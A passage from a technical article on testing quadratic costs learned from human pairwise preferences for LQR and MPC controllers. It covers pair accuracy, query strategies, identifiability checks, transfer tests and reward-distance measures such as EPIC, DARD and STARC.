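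But a quadratic cost can confuse quantities that change together in the data. In the earlier mirror-image example, where the outer two masses always moved identically, entries of 20, 20 and 20 for Q₁₁, Q₁₃ and Q₃₃ ordered every pair as well as the true 40, 0 and 40. If a disturbance later pushes the outer masses equally far in opposite directions, the true price of their positions is 80 times the squared displacement, while the learned price is

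(20 − 40 + 20) p₁² = 0.

With entries very close to these, Q can still be positive definite, and the controller would have almost no incentive to correct these displacements.

### Evidence from language models

Developers of language models also fit rewards to pairwise preferences and usually judge them by pair accuracy, so they have directly studied how pair accuracy relates to performance. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preferences with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they compared the learned reward's accuracy with how much true reward a language model gained when they optimised it for the learned reward instead of the true one.

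The rank correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.75 with best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model itself. So a more accurate reward usually helped, but rewards with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Wen and colleagues suggest that best-of-N is more predictable because it optimises less aggressively. The 90 combinations come from only ten models, so they are not independent. Randomly flipped labels may also produce errors that are less systematic than those caused by correlated features in the robot experiments.

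They also looked at which test pairs best predicted performance. For best-of-N, these were pairs of a middling answer and a poor one. For PPO, they were pairs of a very good answer and a middling one, presumably because strong optimisation produces answers near the top of the ranking. LQR and MPC optimise fully, so a test set of mostly mediocre runs contains few of the comparisons that determine which trajectory they choose.

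Drawing the test answers from the language model to be optimised did not consistently help. Compared with the original test set, it lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. How informative a test set is therefore depends on how good its trajectories are, as well as on which controller produced them.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that reinforcement learning can be slow even when the learned reward ranks every pair of answers correctly. Reinforcement learning improves a language model by making answers with above-average rewards more likely, so progress is slow when all the answers the model is likely to give have almost the same learned reward. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance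 of the learned reward. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the lower bound on this time tenfold.

Razin and colleagues also prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training on one that orders almost every pair wrongly. Such an inaccurate reward can still work if it ranks the best answer first. A reward that puts the best of 1,000 answers first and reverses the order of the other 999 has an accuracy of 0.2%, yet maximising it leads to the best answer. In experiments with language models of up to eight billion parameters, they found that training on a learned reward with a higher variance could lead to better performance than training on the true reward.

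Slow learning of this kind doesn't affect the controllers considered here. LQR calculates its gain directly from the weights, and dividing both Q and R by 1,000 leaves the gain unchanged. MPC solves for its plan at each step instead of learning by trial and error. Slow learning could still be a problem if an engineer used the learned quadratic cost as a reward for reinforcement learning.

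## Which tests would support stronger claims about a learned cost?

A cost can order every test pair correctly and still produce a poor controller, so a claim of good control requires testing the controller. In reinforcement learning, this means training a policy on the learned reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this often takes a lot of computation, and that if the policy behaves badly, the fault may lie in the training instead of the reward. Neither problem is serious with LQR or MPC, which need no training, so the test mainly takes the person's time.

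### Showing that the controller is good

The basic test is to draw new starting states from the region where the machine will operate, run the learned controller and a rival from each, and ask the person which run looks better. If the learned controller wins from all 20 random starts, we can be 95% confident that it would win from at least 86% of starts. Raising the 86% to 95% at the same confidence takes 59 wins in a row. A win rate doesn't show how bad the remaining runs are, so a rare but dangerous failure could go unnoticed.

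How much a learned controller's better performance shows depends on which controller it is compared with. Suppose the one-state machine's true weights are q = r = 1, the training runs have gains of at most 0.3, and the fit gives q = 1 and r = 0.01. Starting from a distance of 1, the learned controller's run has a cost of 1.98 under the true weights, and the best training run has a cost of 2.14. The learned controller beats every controller that produced the training data, but its cost is still 22% above the minimum.

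Better rivals come from changing the learned weights and recomputing the controller:

| r used by the controller (q = 1) | Gain | True cost from a distance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.30 |

The person prefers r = 0.1 to r = 0.01, then 1 to 0.1, and then 1 to 10, which shows that the best r lies between 0.1 and 10. For the three masses, raising and lowering each of the eight diagonal weights would take 16 comparisons per start and still leave the off-diagonal weights untested.

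Even if a model has ranked well, many of these comparisons may still be needed. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) used learned simulators to rank 45 controllers on each of two simulated walking and running tasks. Kendall's tau between the simulated and real rankings was 0.962 on one task and 0.800 on the other. But with a budget of eight real audits, they could certify only 13.2% of their decisions on the first task and none on the second, partly because their confidence intervals were very conservative.

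They also trained some controllers further inside the frozen simulators. One controller's real return fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while its simulated return rose slightly, from 371.6 to 372.9. These figures don't apply directly to a learned cost, which scores a controller's behaviour rather than predicting it. The experiment does show that the result of optimising against a learned model needs to be tested outside that model.

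### Learning from the controller's own runs

El Hasnaouy and colleagues evaluated controllers this way on the three masses, again using the settling-time rule instead of a person to label pairs. Ten MPC controllers with random diagonal weights produced the initial runs. Each learning strategy started with 20 labelled pairs and added 20 more, one at a time, refitting the cost after each new label.

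Their pool-based strategy selected from 280 unlabelled pairs, scoring each by its uncertainty times its diversity. If p is the probability under the current cost that the first run is preferred, the uncertainty is 0.5 − |p − 0.5|, which is highest at a predicted tie. The diversity is the distance to the nearest labelled pair plus the distance between the pair's own two runs. Without the second distance, the strategy would favour pairs of nearly identical runs, because their costs are always nearly equal.

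Their query-synthesis strategy created a new pair of trajectories in each round. It picked a starting state far from all earlier ones and ran two controllers from there, the current learned controller and one chosen at random from a pool of the original ten and the earlier learned ones. After the pair was labelled and the cost function refitted, the new controller was added to the pool.

El Hasnaouy and colleagues then compared the resulting controllers from 200 starts with one learned from 300 labelled pairs:

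| Controller learned from | Average settling time, in steps | Longest settling time | Preferred to the 300-pair controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pairs | 8.86 | 17 | – |
| 40 pairs, pool-based | 8.48 | 13 | from 101 starts, 35 of them with equal settling times |
| 40 pairs, query synthesis | 9.55 | 19 | from 98 starts, 61 of them with equal settling times |

Both strategies also outperformed the ten original controllers and a controller learned from 40 randomly selected pairs. El Hasnaouy and colleagues conclude that, by the stated preference, their controllers were as good as the 300-pair one. The counts reasonably support this, although each share is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. The query-synthesis controller was slower on average and won most of its comparisons through the tie-breaker. When the two controllers settled at the same step, its normalised peak force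 averaged 0.69, compared with 1.16 for the 300-pair controller.

A tie with the 300-pair controller doesn't show that any of these controllers is close to the best possible one. A real application would also need more than 40 answers, because that count leaves out the choice between two fits in every round, which El Hasnaouy and colleagues made from settling times at ten starts. A person would need at least 20 extra comparisons to make these choices, and 200 if they compared the two controllers from every start.

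El Hasnaouy and colleagues warn that query synthesis can get stuck because it has no exploration term. This could happen in the one-state example above. The controller with r = 0.01 beats every rival whose gain is at most 0.3, as the learned cost predicts. Every r below about 1.2 is consistent with those answers, so they don't move the fit towards the true value of 1. New starts don't help, because in this machine they multiply both costs by the same factor. Rivals with a larger r would provide the missing information.

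### Showing that the weights are right

A researcher can test how well the answers determine Q and R by refitting both matrices from many random starting points and on many resampled data sets. The researcher can then divide each result by the combined trace of Q and R, so that a common factor doesn't count as a difference, and report the range of every entry. Resampling whole groups of pairs that begin from the same state is safer than resampling single pairs, because pairs in a group may share trajectories. Two hundred refits would take at most ten minutes at the one to three seconds per fit that Krupa and colleagues reported.

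When the learned cost varies with the random starting point, the solver has usually stopped on a nearly flat part of the loss. If it varies between resampled data sets, a few answers determine the result. In an earlier example, three answers put q/r between 2 and 3.33, and the upper limit came from one near-tie. A resample of three answers, drawn with replacement, misses that near-tie 30% of the time, and q/r can then be 6 or more.

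But refits can agree and still be wrong. For the cart, the penalty on the traces can push every fit towards the same wrong Q. One can check for this by computing the smallest and largest values of each weight that are consistent with all the answers. With the combined trace fixed, finding each value is a convex problem, so the three masses require solving 48 of them. If some answers conflict, one can instead search over all weights whose loss is close to the minimum.

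Reporting the spread of the gain K would also be useful, because an engineer who only wants an LQR controller for the same machine can ignore differences in Q and R that leave K unchanged.

Another check uses the trajectory pairs but not the preference answers. It computes the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Σ, the average of dd' over the pairs. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and the square root of each eigenvalue is the typical change in a pair's cost difference when the weights move one unit along its eigenvector. A small eigenvalue therefore identifies a combination of weights that the pairs barely test.

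For the six same-start pairs made from gains of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the eigenvalues are 27.9 and 0.002, and their square roots are 5.3 and 0.045. The weak direction is almost exactly r. Neither eigenvalue is zero, so checking only the null space would miss this weakness. Eigenvalues depend on units, so a researcher should first rescale the states and inputs until the learned diagonal weights all equal 1. Even large eigenvalues don't guarantee recovery if the pairs are too one-sided.

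A simulation can test whether the whole fitting procedure recovers a known cost. The researcher treats the learned Q and R as the truth, uses them to label the original pairs, and fits new matrices to those labels. If the new matrices differ greatly from the original Q and R, the data can't support a claim to have recovered the true cost, even when the preferences follow an exactly quadratic cost.

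None of these checks shows that the person's preferences are quadratic. For a linear machine, a researcher can test this by showing the same pair of runs at full size and at half size, since a quadratic cost must order them the same way at both sizes. If the person reverses their answer between sizes more often than they do when shown an identical pair twice, no Q and R can fully describe their preferences. Consistent answers would support the quadratic form without proving it, since other costs also order runs the same way at both sizes.

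### Showing that the cost works elsewhere

A controller with the wrong objective can behave perfectly as long as its best option remains available. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The controller goes to A, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

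The test for transfer is to keep Q and R fixed, change the machine, its limits or its starting region, recompute the controller, and collect new comparisons. In reinforcement learning, even training a new controller on the same task can reveal problems with a learned reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from simulated preferences over trajectories supplied by a controller that was training at the same time. They then froze each reward and used it to train controllers from scratch.

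In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, giving the original controller more training between rounds of questions improved its performance but made the new controllers worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the preference data had become concentrated on good behaviour, leaving the reward unreliable for an untrained controller. They saw no significant effect of this kind in their small grid worlds.

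Gleave and colleagues found a similar failure with two rewards learned from demonstrations in a maze. The controllers trained alongside these rewards had average returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 of a controller trained on the true reward. But new controllers trained on the frozen rewards averaged −27.3 and −30.7. A reward learned from preferences did much better, averaging −5.6 in the original maze and −5.0 after the researchers moved the wall.

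LQR and MPC compute their behaviour from the weights, so retraining on the same machine provides no new evidence. Query synthesis may concentrate its data on good runs as the controller improves, so a new machine may need kinds of runs that the person never judged.

The most useful changes to the machine are those for which the refitted costs predict different behaviour. In the one-state example, costs with r = 0.01 and r = 7 both rank the sluggish runs correctly. If the true r is 1, the controllers derived from them are almost equally good on the original machine, with true costs of 1.98 and 2.08. With the weak motor from the previous section, the true costs are 45.9 and 15.6, so the person would clearly prefer the r = 7 controller. That answer would rule out every r below 0.29.

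McKinney and colleagues also tried averaging several learned rewards, each fitted to a resampled data set. In a grid world with two rooms, all new controllers trained on an average of five rewards did at least as well as the originals, while many trained on single rewards did substantially worse. An engineer can average normalised Q and R matrices in the same way. If each fit orders every training pair correctly, the averaged cost will too, but averaging doesn't remove an error that all the fits share.

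A successful test on one new machine is weak evidence that the learned cost will suit very different ones. The person may also want a different trade-off on a new machine. Someone who penalised force because the old motor was noisy may not mind force when the motor is quiet, so even a perfectly recovered cost could be wrong for the new machine.

### Measuring the distance to a known cost

In a simulation where the true cost is known, researchers can compare the learned cost with it directly. Gleave and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) for this purpose. EPIC treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a positive factor and potential-based shaping, because such rewards give the same best behaviour under any dynamics.

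EPIC first removes the shaping. For a move from state x to state y with input u, it replaces the reward R(x, u, y) with

R(x, u, y) + the average of [ γR(y, U, Y) − R(x, U, Y) − γR(X, U, Y) ],

where X and Y are independent random states, U is a random input and γ is the discount factor. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

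For the one-state machine without discounting, the adjusted reward is −(qy² + ru²) plus a constant. If y² and u² vary independently and equally, the EPIC distance is the sine of half the angle between the weight vectors. With true weights q = r = 1 and a learned q of 1, this gives:

| Learned r | EPIC distance | Extra true cost of the LQR controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 3.0% |
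| 7 | 0.32 | 28% |
| 20 | 0.36 | 79% |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 22% |

The cost function with r = 0.01 is the farthest from the true one, but it doesn't give the worst controller on the original machine. It does give the worst controller with the weaker motor, where that controller's true cost is 4.4 times the minimum, compared with 2.3 times for r = 20. EPIC ignores the dynamics of any particular machine, so it is more relevant to transfer than to control of the original machine.

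Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance guarantees low regret for the optimal controller, provided that the chosen distribution covers the moves the controllers make. They also built a reward that matched the true one except near a single rarely visited state, where it was much too high. Controllers trained on this reward did very badly, but its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on moves from random behaviour. The distance was 0.397 on moves from a mix of random and expert behaviour. The distances in the table above also depend on the distribution, and the one for r = 0.01 would fall from 0.38 to 0.05 if u² varied only a tenth as much as y².

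EPIC's random states include pairs that no machine could move between in one step. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that a learned reward can take arbitrary values on such moves. Like EPIC, their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) is unaffected by positive scaling and shaping, but it draws next states from a model of the machine. In a simulated arm task, controllers trained on a preference-learned reward had an average return of 32.8, compared with 82.3 for those trained on a reward learned from numerical labels. EPIC put the preference-learned reward closer to the true reward than the label-learned one, while DARD correctly put it farther away.

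The advantage largely disappears for a quadratic cost, which doesn't depend on the next state. Wulfe and colleagues also warn that DARD is poorly suited to smooth rewards with short time steps, because noise can outweigh the small differences between nearby moves. A quadratic cost for a controller that acts five times a second may fit that description.

For claims about one machine, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all controllers of that machine in the same order. They prove that these distances give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, and that EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of regret. Their theorems assume discounting and finitely many states, but by the same reasoning the cart's interchangeable Q matrices should count as equivalent. EPIC separates them because they give different controllers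 on another cart.

All these distances need a reference reward, which is missing when the preferences come from a person. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a substitute from a large set of human answers. If the substitute is within ε of the person's true reward, the learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the substitute plus ε. Using this bound still requires establishing ε. They also suggest looking for clusters of similar rewards learned from different data or by different methods. Agreement among these rewards is weaker evidence when all the fits use the same penalty.

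### Scoring a cost against human rankings

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) compare a candidate reward's ranking with a person's, so they don't need a true reward. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is Kendall's tau with a correction for ties, so without ties it gives no information beyond pair accuracy on the same trajectories. They prove that shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged if and only if the compared items share the same distribution of starting states. The coefficient therefore can't distinguish the cart's interchangeable Q matrices either.

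In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid game. They picked the function that trained better controllers 65% of the time when they saw only the formulas, and 93% of the time when they also saw coefficients computed from a ranking of 12 trajectories. In this game, those coefficients correlated highly with coefficients computed from 1,200 trajectories. A formula again supplied the ranking. The study supports using rankings to choose between candidate reward functions, but the better of two candidates can still be poor.

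Muslimani and colleagues also allow comparisons between probability distributions over trajectories, which can reveal more than ordinary pairs. For the sluggish one-state runs, suppose the person chooses between a run with gain 0.2 for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of gain 0.3 and a 20% chance of gain 0.1. With q = r = 1, the gamble has the lower expected cost, 2.77 against 2.89. With q = 1 and r = 7, the certain run has the lower cost, 3.56 against 3.68. If the person judges gambles by expected cost, their choice would distinguish these two cost functions, which agree on all six ordinary pairs.

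In *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), Brown, Schneider and colleagues aim to verify an agent's values with a "driver's test" that asks as few questions as possible. According to *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), exact verification involves checking the agent's behaviour in every possible state, which is often impossible. Brown and colleagues therefore also propose approximate tests, and prove that under certain conditions a fixed number of questions can cover infinitely many environments.

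An LQR controller can be tested in only a few states because its rule is linear. If its forces match the person's ideal forces in six linearly independent states of the three masses, and the ideal rule is also linear, they match in every state. However, the person would have to specify the ideal forces, which is much harder than choosing between two runs. Passing this test would verify the controller on this machine, but not Q and R.

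### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim | Test that would support it | What pair accuracy alone contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The cost predicts this person's preferences on similar pairs | Accuracy on pairs of new trajectories, compared with simple baselines and the person's own consistency | Most of the evidence, if the test pairs are suitable |
| Its controller is better than the existing ones | Human comparisons from many new starts in the operating region | A reason to try the controller |
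| Its controller is close to the best | The same comparisons, with rivals that cover changes to the weights in every relevant direction | Excludes some bad weights, but only if the test runs include good controllers |
| Q and R are right up to scale | A narrow range of weights that fit the answers, without help from the penalty, and evidence that the preferences are quadratic | Shows that the weights are compatible with most answers |
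| The cost works on another machine | New human comparisons on that machine, with a recomputed controller | Very little, unless the test pairs include that machine |
| The cost is close to a known true cost | EPIC for changing dynamics or a STARC distance for one machine, with broad coverage of states and inputs | The share of tested pairs on which the two costs agree |
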